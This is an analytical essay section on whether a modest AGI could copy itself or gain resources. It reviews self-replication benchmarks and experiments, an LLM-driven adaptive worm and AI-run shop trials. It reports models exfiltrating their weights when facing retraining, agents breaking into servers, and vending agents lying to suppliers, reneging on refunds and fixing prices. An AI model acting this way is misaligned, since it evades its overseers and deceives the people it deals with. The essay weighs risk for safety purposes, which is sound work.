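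On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a *worm* onto the early internet from a computer at MIT. A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine without anyone's help. The Morris worm followed fixed instructions, and its main part ran on only two kinds of computer. But Clifford Stoll, a systems administrator who helped fight it, found about 2,000 infected machines within fifteen hours.

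Morris said he hadn't meant to do any damage. But he suspected that administrators would protect clean machines by making them report that they were already infected, so he had the worm install another copy 14 percent of the time even when a machine reported an infection. The copies piled up until the computers were too slow to use. Regional networks disconnected for several days, and Stoll estimated the total cost at between $100,000 and $10 million.

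Either intelligence or the ability to copy oneself can exist without the other, so step 4 is right that intelligence does not guarantee self-replication. The human example is weaker than it looks, though. People can't copy themselves because nobody knows how to read out a brain, and there would be no spare body to put the result in. An AI with the same intellect would not face that obstacle, because it is already a file.

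### Copyable, copied and self-replicating

It helps to keep apart whether somebody could copy an AI, whether anybody does, and whether the AI can do it alone.

Every AI can be copied, because a trained model is a file of numbers plus some software to run it. The same is true of any program, however intelligent it is, and being copied requires no ability in the AI.

Owners copy an AI when they want more of it. People put chess programs on millions of phones, and a company may run thousands of copies of a popular model. An AI that couldn't install software could therefore still exist in enormous numbers, with whatever abilities many copies have together.

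*Self-replication* is an AI system's skill at setting up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. Technicians routinely do the same kind of work when they install AI models on new servers. Most adults couldn't do it today, but many could learn.

Some people define self-replication more strictly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes it as a model creating copies of itself without anyone explicitly prompting it to. This definition includes the model's motive as well as its ability. If researchers tell a model to spread, their experiment can't show self-replication in this sense, even if the model succeeds. Part of the disagreement over recent results comes from this difference in definition.

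A looser use of "copying itself" would also include a language model that somebody packed into an ordinary computer worm. The worm would spread the model, but the model's intelligence would contribute nothing, and the worm would be no harder to stop than any other. Step 4 is about cases where the model spreads through its own ability.

### What self-replication takes

To copy itself, an AI agent needs its weights, a second machine with enough memory and processing power, and working software to run the weights and connect them to tools. The copy then has to stay undetected, or at least stay running, long enough to be useful.

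How hard it is to get a model's weights depends on who made it. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model from a public website. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private. An agent running on one of those models normally reaches it over the internet, with no more access to the weights than a customer has.

The other difficulty in copying a model is its size. A conventional worm is a few megabytes at most. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, used an open model with 122 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights file), which took up about 119 gigabytes. This is tens of thousands of times larger than a worm, and would take over two and a half hours to send at 100 megabits a second. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*,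 puts some leading models at more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, such a model would fill the memory of more than sixty top-end 80-gigabyte AI chips, which would all have to work together. Few places outside a data centre have that kind of equipment, and its owners tend to notice unauthorised use.

In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, says it is infeasible at present for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate itself, because of the resources it would need. Other experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic.

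Smaller models are easier to move and hide, but they are also less able to move themselves. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) describes putting a model with 1 billion parameters, a 768-megabyte file, on the cheap computer that controls some of the lights and heating at home. The model had a list of three devices it was allowed to control. It followed its other rules, but tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. A model like that could fit on a vast number of poorly protected gadgets, but it could hardly organise its own escape from one to another.

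So for now there is a trade-off between skill and portability. Whether a modest AGI could copy itself depends largely on how small a model can be and still have the skill to do so.

### Testing the parts separately

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench, a benchmark that breaks a model's ability to copy itself into 20 families of tasks. These cover four areas: obtaining the weights, obtaining computing power and the money for it, installing the model on that hardware, and keeping it running there. In one task the model has to pass a financial service's identity checks, and in another it has to buy computing time from a cloud provider.

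As Air and colleagues report the results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, achieved a "pass@10" above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@10} = 1 - (1 - q)^{10}$$

and this exceeds one half as soon as $q$ exceeds about 6.7 percent. A model could fail thirteen times out of fourteen and still clear the bar. That is a reasonable standard for a system that can keep trying unnoticed, but a very generous one if the first clumsy attempt would get it caught.

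The UK AI Security Institute later reported plain success rates for 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60 percent. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but they struggled to install themselves on a new machine and keep access to it. The institute thought models were still unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, partly because the tasks were simplified.

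RepliBench also scores its four areas separately, whereas a model copying itself in the real world would have to succeed in all of them in a row. If a model had a 60 percent chance of succeeding in each area, and the chances were independent, it would complete the whole sequence only about 13 percent of the time.

### From one server to the next

Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in May 2026. In the main experiment, an agent ran on one simulated computer, and a second computer hosted a web application with a deliberate flaw. The researchers told the agent to break into the second computer and install a complete working model there, then left it alone. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. Some models refused in some runs, which the success rates exclude.

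| Model | Runs refused | Runs attempted | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42 | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46 | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | 77 | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B (open) | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open) | 0 | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 11 | 48 | 16 (33%) |

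Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the rise from 6 to 81 percent took nine months. That rise is much too large to be due to chance. The two scores of 33 percent are less certain, because with so few runs the true rates could be from about 20 to 50 percent.

The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so instead of copying themselves, they were told to install Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their scores therefore measure skill at installing a large model on a captured machine. The Qwen agents did copy their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B's result is the most informative in the table because that model copied itself and is small. It has 27 billion parameters, less than 1 percent of Nolan's figure for the largest models, and runs on a single AI chip.

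Breaking in was often easier than producing a working copy. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the second computer in all 37 of its attempts but produced only 6 working copies. It transferred the weights in 32 runs and started the software in 26, but in most of those 26 the new model never responded. It lacked competence at ordinary computer administration. Air and colleagues attribute most of the late failures by cooperative agents to transfers that timed out or agents that ran out of working memory, "rather than capability limits". That seems too generous, because an agent that loses its place halfway through a long job lacks a capability that replication requires.

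The spread stops if a copy can't copy itself again, so the researchers also tested chains. In one demonstration, they gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada, and it copied itself to a machine in the United States. That copy then copied itself to a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy did so to one in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. Each machine had a different security flaw, though the researchers had set up the network so that each copy found its next target under the same name.

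Chains were much less reliable in repeated trials. When Qwen3.5-122B started from a machine that an earlier agent had set up, it produced a working copy in 9 percent of attempts at the second step and 6 percent at the third. It refused in none of the 114 runs at the second step, but in 327 of the 421 at the third. Most chains would therefore end early because a copy failed. The few that got further might end because a copy refused, unless somebody had removed the safety training, which is fairly easy to do to an open model.

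For the number of copies to grow, each copy has to make more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. At a success rate of 33 percent, that takes more than three suitable targets per copy, and at 6 percent it takes about seventeen. Each replication took between 30 and 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder, so time would not be the main obstacle. Suitable targets are rare, because they have to be reachable, badly protected and equipped with a powerful AI chip. Air and colleagues think finding them is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test that step. Their test targets also had none of the firewalls, intrusion alarms and other layers of defence that a real company would have, and they stored login details in places where real companies seldom keep them.

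Outside experts quoted in Live Science had mixed views of the study. Watkins called it "an agentic system performing a sequence of fairly standard cybersecurity intrusion tasks" and was more worried about criminals using such agents than about agents roaming the internet on their own. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who leads innovation at HIM Business School, described the result as "more a worm with a planner attached", but thought the speed of improvement was new.

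Both descriptions seem fair, but neither does much to support step 4. The argument depends on self-replication being a special ability that an ordinary AGI might well lack. If self-replication is only a series of standard tasks, a system that is good at standard tasks can probably do it.

### A worm that can change its plan

Patching the flaws that an ordinary worm relies on will stop it. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) asked in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* whether a worm that carried a language model could work out a different approach for each machine. The team, mostly at the University of Toronto, used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one AI chip. In each of fifteen runs, they released the worm into a sealed virtual network of 33 machines, including servers, office computers and household-type devices, and let it run for seven days without human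 help.

On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 percent of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. The worm also got into machines through three flaws that became public only after the model's training ended, because it could read the published warnings about them.

A small device can't run a language model, so a copy of the worm on such a device sent its queries to machines with AI chips that the worm had already captured. At the start of each run, chips outside the network handled these queries, as if the worm had captured them earlier. Sharing the model partly solves the size problem, since a few powerful machines can serve many weak ones, but the worm still has to find some powerful machines.

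The conditions favoured the worm, because every machine had at least one flaw it could exploit and none ran active defence software. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that real networks mix weak machines with well-protected ones, so their experiment doesn't test whether the worm could find the weak ones or avoid detection. They also chose not to make the worm good at hiding. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who was not directly involved, told Scientific American that the work was a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures quickly.

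The model also had a lot of help. Earlier researchers had dismissed models this small as too weak for the job because they lose track of passwords they have already found, repeat failed attempts and write faulty code. Guan and colleagues wrote software that split the job into eight phases, kept notes, supplied technical knowledge when the model needed it and made it abandon approaches that were not working. They conclude that small models already make good enough decisions and mainly lack information. One could equally credit the skill to the combination of model and software, a good part of which people had built. This makes little difference to safety once the software exists, because the worm carries the software with it. It matters more for the child argument, because a modest AGI without such software might be unable to do the same.

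### Cheap household devices

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study that looked at devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. These devices exist in huge numbers and often have poor security. Copies of an AI model spread across them would be hard to shut down, because there would be no central place to switch them off.

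They first checked whether small models could run on such devices and install themselves there. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. They also split Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each, because no single box had enough memory. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, or around 18 words a minute. At that speed, an agent that needed 100,000 tokens to plan and carry out its next move would take about three days. Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to be slow, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days.

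The test of the full cycle used a firewalled network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four out of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

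The small models improved when they left notes for later copies. Nolan reports that their success rate at the set-up task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones.

Zhou and Freeman list some serious limits, which The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) sets out beside the objections. The imitation devices let anyone connect without a login, so the results are an upper bound on what would happen in the real world. The devices were also too small to run the model that directed the copying, which stayed on a separate server throughout, so what ended up running on them was a different system. Saxton quotes Zhou and Freeman as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

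Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, criticized the study harshly in a post that Nolan quotes. He objected that the researchers had used their own software to launch the agents, told the agents to spread and left the target machines open. He said they had "engineered" the experiment to succeed, and that it still didn't show what the headline claimed. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, viewed the study more favorably, as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

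Kurtzer's objections vary in strength. Telling an agent to spread removes the question of motive, but the study was about capability, and asking an agent to spread is the obvious way to find out whether it can. The objection that the machines were open is stronger, because getting in is part of spreading and GLM-5.2 did not have to do it. The separate server is the most damaging fact, because a population of small devices that relies on one big computer has the kind of off switch that, according to the study, would be missing.

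These limits apply less to the other experiments. Qwen3.6-27B broke into its targets, copied its own weights onto them and ran from each new machine, although these were powerful servers rather than television boxes. The Toronto worm also used a small model, but with much more elaborate support. So small models can already combine the steps on a weakly protected server with a good AI chip, though not yet on cheap, unfamiliar devices under Anthropic's conditions.

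Zhou and Freeman estimated that if small models kept improving at their past rate, one would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and that small replicators might be possible soon afterwards. As of early December 2026, the forecast remains open. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy, but its successor of the same size did so in 13 percent of attempts, which shows that rapid improvement at a fixed size is possible. Even if the forecast comes true, it will only mean that a small model can pass a simplified test.

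### How closely the skill follows general ability

Step 4 holds for AI systems as well as for people and worms. GPT-5 was about as good as an adult at finding a hidden rule by running its own experiments, which takes general reasoning, but it and GPT-5.1 together failed in all 132 of their attempts to copy themselves.

But the gap closed quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4, which succeeded a third of the time, in March 2026. Air and colleagues did not train any model to replicate, and they ran the open models with ordinary software for coding agents. Customers have innocent reasons to want the abilities that had been missing, such as completing a long file transfer and checking that a server works. A developer trying only to build a better assistant for programmers would therefore tend to produce a better replicator as well.

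For copying, this is a reason to put $p$, the chance that a modest AGI would have the abilities in step 4, well above zero. The systems that showed part of the skill were not the best available. Some were open models small enough to run on one chip, and any AGI that does office work about as well as an adult would presumably be better at administering computers than those systems were. An AGI with only the abilities of a four-year-old could not copy itself, and neither could a more capable one whose weights were too large to move or out of its reach.

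An AI that can copy itself also won't do so unless somebody or something prompts it to. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate, but models have tried under pressure in staged situations. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than half of the models tested attempted to copy themselves when given demanding operational goals and access to a group of servers. They also cite one in which Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials after training on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5 percent without that training. These results suggest that the motive depends heavily on circumstances, but a person who wants to build a worm can supply it with a one-sentence instruction.

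Anthropic and OpenAI now treat replication as less of a warning sign than they used to. Anthropic's safety policy originally listed it as a reason for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version dropped it. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. These changes may reflect a view like Watkins's, that copying is not the main danger, but they also mean that fewer people have to act when a new model is good at it.

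No experiment has tested whether a copy could survive for months while people tried to remove it. The Toronto runs lasted a week, and nobody tried to remove the copies. A copy on a captured machine is at risk because the owner may notice the traffic, the electricity bill or the missing computing power. A rented machine is safer. Renting a chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year, and an AI that could earn that much would not need to break into other people's machines.

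## Whether general intelligence includes the ability to gain resources

An AI that could earn $18,000 a year could rent its own chip and wouldn't need to use other people's computers. Being intelligent doesn't guarantee that a system could earn this much. A well-known idea in AI safety is that almost every kind of intelligent agent would want resources, but wanting them doesn't make an agent able to get them, just as most people would like a million dollars and don't have it.

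### Reasons to want resources

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that a few things would help an agent achieve almost any final goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out a version of it in 2008, and Bostrom later gave it its usual form. Bostrom lists staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter, developing technology and acquiring resources. An AI whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi could use more computers, and one whose only goal was to paint a logo on the moon could use a great deal of money.

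Bostrom infers that agents will probably pursue these things because they would help. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to this inference. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but is not trying to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and might well fail. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what the attempt would require, how likely it is to succeed and what the alternatives are. An AI of modest ability that is bad at business would probably fail at it, so it has less reason to try.

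Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. In the model, every way the world could turn out gets a random score for how much the agent likes it, and the agent picks the option with the highest expected score. Gallow finds three biases that make the agent more likely to choose some options than others.

- *Leaving less to chance.* A gamble averages the scores of many outcomes, so its expected score is usually middling. A certain outcome is more often the best thing on offer, or the worst. The effect can be small: in one example with three options, the probabilities are 38, 33 and 29 percent.
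- *Keeping one's desires.* Suppose the agent will soon choose between *a* and *b*, and new desires would make it choose *a*. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever of two outcomes it now prefers. If it changes them, it gets a third outcome, *a* with altered desires. Each of the three is equally likely to be its favourite, so it keeps its desires two times out of three.
- *Having more choices later.* Suppose the agent can take today's prize or wait for another, and there are $n$ prizes in all. Today's prize is its favourite with probability $1/n$, so it waits with probability $1 - 1/n$. With ten prizes, that is 90 percent.

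Gallow finds no general bias towards gaining resources. For example, an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would deliver it later if it stopped to get rich first.

Money keeps options open, but a bias towards more choices is not always a bias towards money. Gallow points out that an option can allow further choices without guaranteeing them. In one example, a safe option ends the game, while a round of Russian roulette leads, if the agent survives, to the same choice again. The bias counts in favour of pulling the trigger, even though doing so does not gain the agent power. In ordinary commercial life, however, choices and resources usually do go together, since a person with savings can do nearly everything that a person without savings can do, and more.

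The assumption of random desires is easier to attack. Gallow grants it for the sake of argument but notes that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than anything else. Some tasks, such as fetching milk, take few resources, but running a business consists largely of gaining them. An AI with that job has a reason to seek money whether or not instrumental convergence is true.

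Philosophers disagree about how strong the convergence argument is. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that it needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sympathise with Gallow's doubts and add that an agent can want power, as most states do, without wanting it enough to destroy everyone else. But nobody on either side has shown that an agent with a reason to seek resources would be any good at getting them.

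### Cats, emus and clever people

In a talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski argues that intelligence gives its owner surprisingly little control. Stephen Hawking was one of the most brilliant people in the world, but he was almost completely paralysed and couldn't have talked an unwilling cat into its carrier. Cegłowski thinks a new AI would be in the same position, because it would sit on a server and have to talk to people to get what it wanted. Albert Einstein could move, but he would have had to use force on the cat, and even that might have failed. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns went after emus that were eating farmers' crops, but the birds scattered and mostly escaped. Cegłowski also describes a roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who did little but play World of Warcraft.

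The roommate example is about motive. The animal examples do show that intelligence doesn't turn into control by itself, but Hawking could easily have got the cat into the carrier by asking someone else to do it. He could achieve a great deal through other people because they understood him and were willing to help, or were paid to. An AI on a server also talks to people, so it might get things done the same way. The emus didn't win in the long run. The government later offered bounties, and local hunters killed tens of thousands of them. Paying people worked better than machine guns, and someone of ordinary intelligence could think of it.

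Chollet made a more systematic case in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that intelligence is always tied to a situation, because a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive for long. Most people with extremely high IQs do nothing extraordinary, because their circumstances limit them more than their brains do. On this view, an AI couldn't become powerful just by having a better brain.

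This is a good objection to the idea of a mind that grows powerful in isolation. It is less reassuring about the systems that companies sell, because they are made for the human situation. They learn from human writing, and their developers connect them to the websites, inboxes and payment systems that people use.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, gives the fullest version of the sceptical argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), although she thinks the risk is still a reasonable concern. She was writing about AI somewhat smarter than any human, so her doubts apply even more strongly to a human-level AI. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his power to other people's discoveries, the things they built,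 and institutions such as banks that help strangers cooperate.

Even within one society, intelligence seems to bring only a moderate advantage. Grace cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. Elected politicians are only slightly smarter than the people who elect them, and Mensa, the club for people with high IQs, doesn't have major influence in the world. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

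Anthropic's *Project Deal* experiment found a similar advantage among AI agents. For a week, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for the company's employees. According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, 69 employees took part and the deals came to just over $4,000, or about $22 each. Some agents ran on Opus, Anthropic's stronger model, and others on the weaker Haiku. Opus agents got $2.68 more per item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference is about 11 or 12 percent of the average price, which is useful but too small to make anyone powerful quickly. The people with the weaker agent didn't clearly notice that they were doing worse.

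Grace herself gives the best reply to the story of Alice and Bob, which is that if people get their power from shared knowledge and cooperation, AI systems can too. She guesses that they would easily beat humans at absorbing what humanity has written down and at coordinating with one another. Some useful knowledge isn't written down, since people also learn by copying each other and by using machines that somebody else designed, but an AI that worked alongside people could pick up some of it too.

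The story also gives people less reason to take comfort in an AI's modest intelligence. Bob isn't clever, but he can still get far more done than Alice. If individual intelligence contributes so little to power, then limiting an AI to Bob's intelligence does little to limit its power. The AI would instead be limited by lacking Bob's position in society. Grace notes that people might not pay AI systems, listen to them or let them own anything, and that any wages would probably go to the systems' owners. She also thinks employers have good reason to be wary of AI workers, because nobody can yet verify what such a system values.

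### Average ability and average returns

Even if an AI could keep what it earned, an AI of average ability entering a competitive market should expect average returns, and for an AI those could be very low.

If a freelance job pays an average adult $25 an hour, an AI that does the work equally well on a chip that rents for $2 an hour would at first make a profit of $23 an hour. But anyone else can rent a chip, run the same model or a similar one, and charge $20, then $10. The price should keep falling until it is close to $2, and at that point only the company that owns the chips would make much money from the work.

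Investing is easier than working, because anybody can earn roughly the market's return by buying an index fund, but everyone else's wealth grows too. Suppose an AI starts with $100,000, earns 5 percent a year and never spends any, while the world's total wealth of roughly $500 trillion grows by 3 percent a year. The AI's share grows by a factor of 1.05/1.03, or just under 2 percent, each year. To own one percent of the world's wealth, it would need to multiply its share by 50 million, which would take about 900 years.

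So an AI of average ability won't take over the world by honest trade, at least not on its own. However, prices take time to fall, and the first AI able to do some kind of work might earn a lot before competitors arrived. An AI could also do smaller harm with a few thousand dollars, by running a fraud or renting computers for an attack. And an AI that runs on somebody else's computer without paying has no costs to cover, so even the $2 job is pure profit.

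### A fridge, some baskets and an iPad

The evidence on whether AI systems can earn even average returns comes largely from tests in which they run shops. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI for safety, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a tiny shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic described the business as a good preliminary test of an AI's ability to "manage and acquire economic resources". The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. It could search the web, keep notes and ask for help with physical work. Andon Labs employees filled the fridge and also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

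Claudius was good at finding suppliers, but its shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sell for $15 online in the United States, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It told some customers to send their payments to an account that didn't exist. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted cubes too, and Claudius bought a lot of them and sold them for less than it had paid. It also gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When somebody pointed this out, it announced a plan to stop offering discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

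Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which went better. Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and gave Claudius a web browser, software to track customers and a record of what each item had cost. Claudius also had to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer. The business expanded to New York and London and mostly stopped having loss-making weeks. An AI chief executive called Seymour Cash was less helpful. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds.

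Claudius was still easy to fool. It and Seymour Cash were ready to sign a contract for the future delivery of onions, a type of contract that has been illegal in the United States since 1958. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic then let reporters at The Wall Street Journal try to break the system in their own newsroom. According to Futurism, the AI there started with $1,000 and went broke ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

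These customers were unusually hostile, and many of them were experts on AI. But making money in the real world also requires keeping it from people who want it, so a shopkeeper that gives its stock to anyone with a good story lacks an important part of the skill. Anthropic suspects that many of the mistakes came from training the model to be helpful, which made it act like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, Claudius did badly partly because of its motives, and a greedier model of the same intelligence might have done better.

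### Less generous shopkeepers

Later models have pursued money more aggressively, at least in simulations. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, and handles late deliveries and refund requests. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs, which built the test, estimates that a person with a strong strategy could reach roughly $63,000.

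TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The highest is about 13 percent of the human estimate. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported an average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, but this can't be compared directly with the other results because it comes from a version of the test in which several AI models run competing machines. Even $11,182 would only just pay for a year's rent of the cheapest chip that can run a capable small model, although several agents could share one chip.

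How the models made money is more worrying than how much they made. Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired chocolate bar and then didn't pay it, reasoning that "every dollar matters". It also fixed the price of bottled water with a competitor. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, a model from 2026, lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other business simulations, the same model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

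The instructions told the models to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance, so this isn't evidence that they want money for its own sake. They may also have suspected that the customers weren't real. But their behaviour does show that an owner can make a model seek resources aggressively with one sentence, much as a person can make a model copy itself. The aggression didn't make the models good at business, since the human estimate is still several times higher than what they earned.

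The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, tests whether AI can do work that people already pay for. It gives agents paid freelance projects that human professionals had completed, in fields such as design, architecture and video, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the results. At its release, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of 240 projects. That figure is more than a year old, and agents have improved so much since then that it is a poor guide to what they could earn today. It was also an average over very different kinds of work, and an AI could support itself by doing only one kind well.

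### Real shops in 2026

Andon Labs has also moved from simulations to larger businesses in the real world. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop and the goal of making a profit. Luna posted job advertisements, interviewed people and hired staff. It said it would turn a profit in three months.

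About five months after the shop opened, $60,000 of the $100,000 was left. A reporter from SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), found no other customers there on a sunny afternoon and little that anyone would need. The shop earned far less than the AI cost to run. Felix Carson, a human clerk, told IEEE Spectrum that he was more or less running the shop himself while the AI worked through a checklist. An AI-managed café in Stockholm had a similar start. By mid-May 2026 it had sold about $5,700 of food and drink and spent most of a budget of over $21,000, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*.

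New shops run by humans often lose money in their first months too. Two businesses are also a very small sample, and neither was compared with a similar shop run by a human. Still, Luna had a good location, generous funding and staff who covered for its mistakes, such as its repeated requests to remove an electrical cover it mistook for a loose coaster. An average adult with the same advantages would probably have noticed sooner that the stock wasn't selling.

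Skill at mathematics or programming doesn't automatically bring skill at business. Models that write excellent software have run shops that few people want to visit. Part of the reason may be that developers can train models on whether a program works, whereas a shop takes months to succeed or fail and does so for many reasons at once.

### Other ways to get money

Earning is only one way to gain resources, and it may be the hardest. An AI could also steal them, persuade people to hand them over, or receive them from its owner.

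An AI that is very bad at running a shop might still be competent at stealing, because stealing takes technical skill, where AI systems are much more advanced. The agents at Palisade Research and the University of Toronto stole computing power when they took control of other machines, and the better agents succeeded in most of their attempts. Stolen money is harder to use than a stolen computer, because banks can freeze accounts and reverse payments.

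Persuasion takes social skill. Grace imagines a world in which AI systems own nothing, but speak so movingly that people are always at risk of willingly giving them power. In the office shops, it was mostly people who persuaded the AI, talking it out of its goods, but they knew they were dealing with an AI and were trying to beat it. A romance scammer doesn't need to win every conversation, because one victim in a thousand may be enough, and an AI can hold a thousand conversations at once.

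An AI trying to make money, whether by theft or honest trade, would run into legally required identity checks. Banks have to check a customer's identity, usually with official documents and sometimes with a live picture of the customer's face. Cloud providers ask for a payment card, and getting one means going through a bank. An AI has no passport, so it would have to forge one, borrow a human's identity or avoid the checks. One of the tasks in RepliBench is to get past them. Cryptocurrency avoids some of these checks, since any program can create a wallet without showing a document, but the exchanges that turn the coins into ordinary money usually ask for one.

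An AI's lack of legal standing is a separate barrier. An AI that fooled a bank into opening an account would not legally own the money in it, and couldn't go to court if someone took it. Nor can an AI legally enter a contract or employ anyone. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna's two full-time workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. These barriers make it hard for an AI to openly build up its own wealth. They wouldn't stop an AI with a human accomplice, who could own a company on paper and do what the AI suggested.

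None of these barriers matters if the owner provides the resources. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card and signed the lease, so Luna didn't need to earn money, forge a document or persuade an investor. The same company now offers a platform called Pion, which lets people hand a business over to AI agents that have email, a phone, a browser and banking. The agent acts under its owner's name, so the owner is the bank's customer and the landlord's tenant. This kind of delegation requires no skill from the AI, only an owner who expects it to be useful. Luna's case suggests that owners may hand over large sums well before that expectation is justified.

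Owners can be more careful. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius a browser but no way to pay, so a human had to approve every purchase. But each approval takes a person's time, and people use agents mainly to save time.

Step 4 is right that general intelligence doesn't guarantee the ability to gain resources, and the evidence for this is stronger than it is for copying. In tests so far, AI agents have improved at business but remained well below a skilled human, and the real shops they ran in 2026 lost money. A modest AGI could plausibly be unable to support itself by honest work. But this gives only limited support to the conclusion in step 6, because a system that can't earn money can still spend, lose or misuse money it has been given. The main risk from delegated money is local damage, since the owner can usually cancel the card once the damage is discovered.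 For a takeover, an AI would need resources that its owner couldn't take back.

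## Whether AGI can start below average human ability

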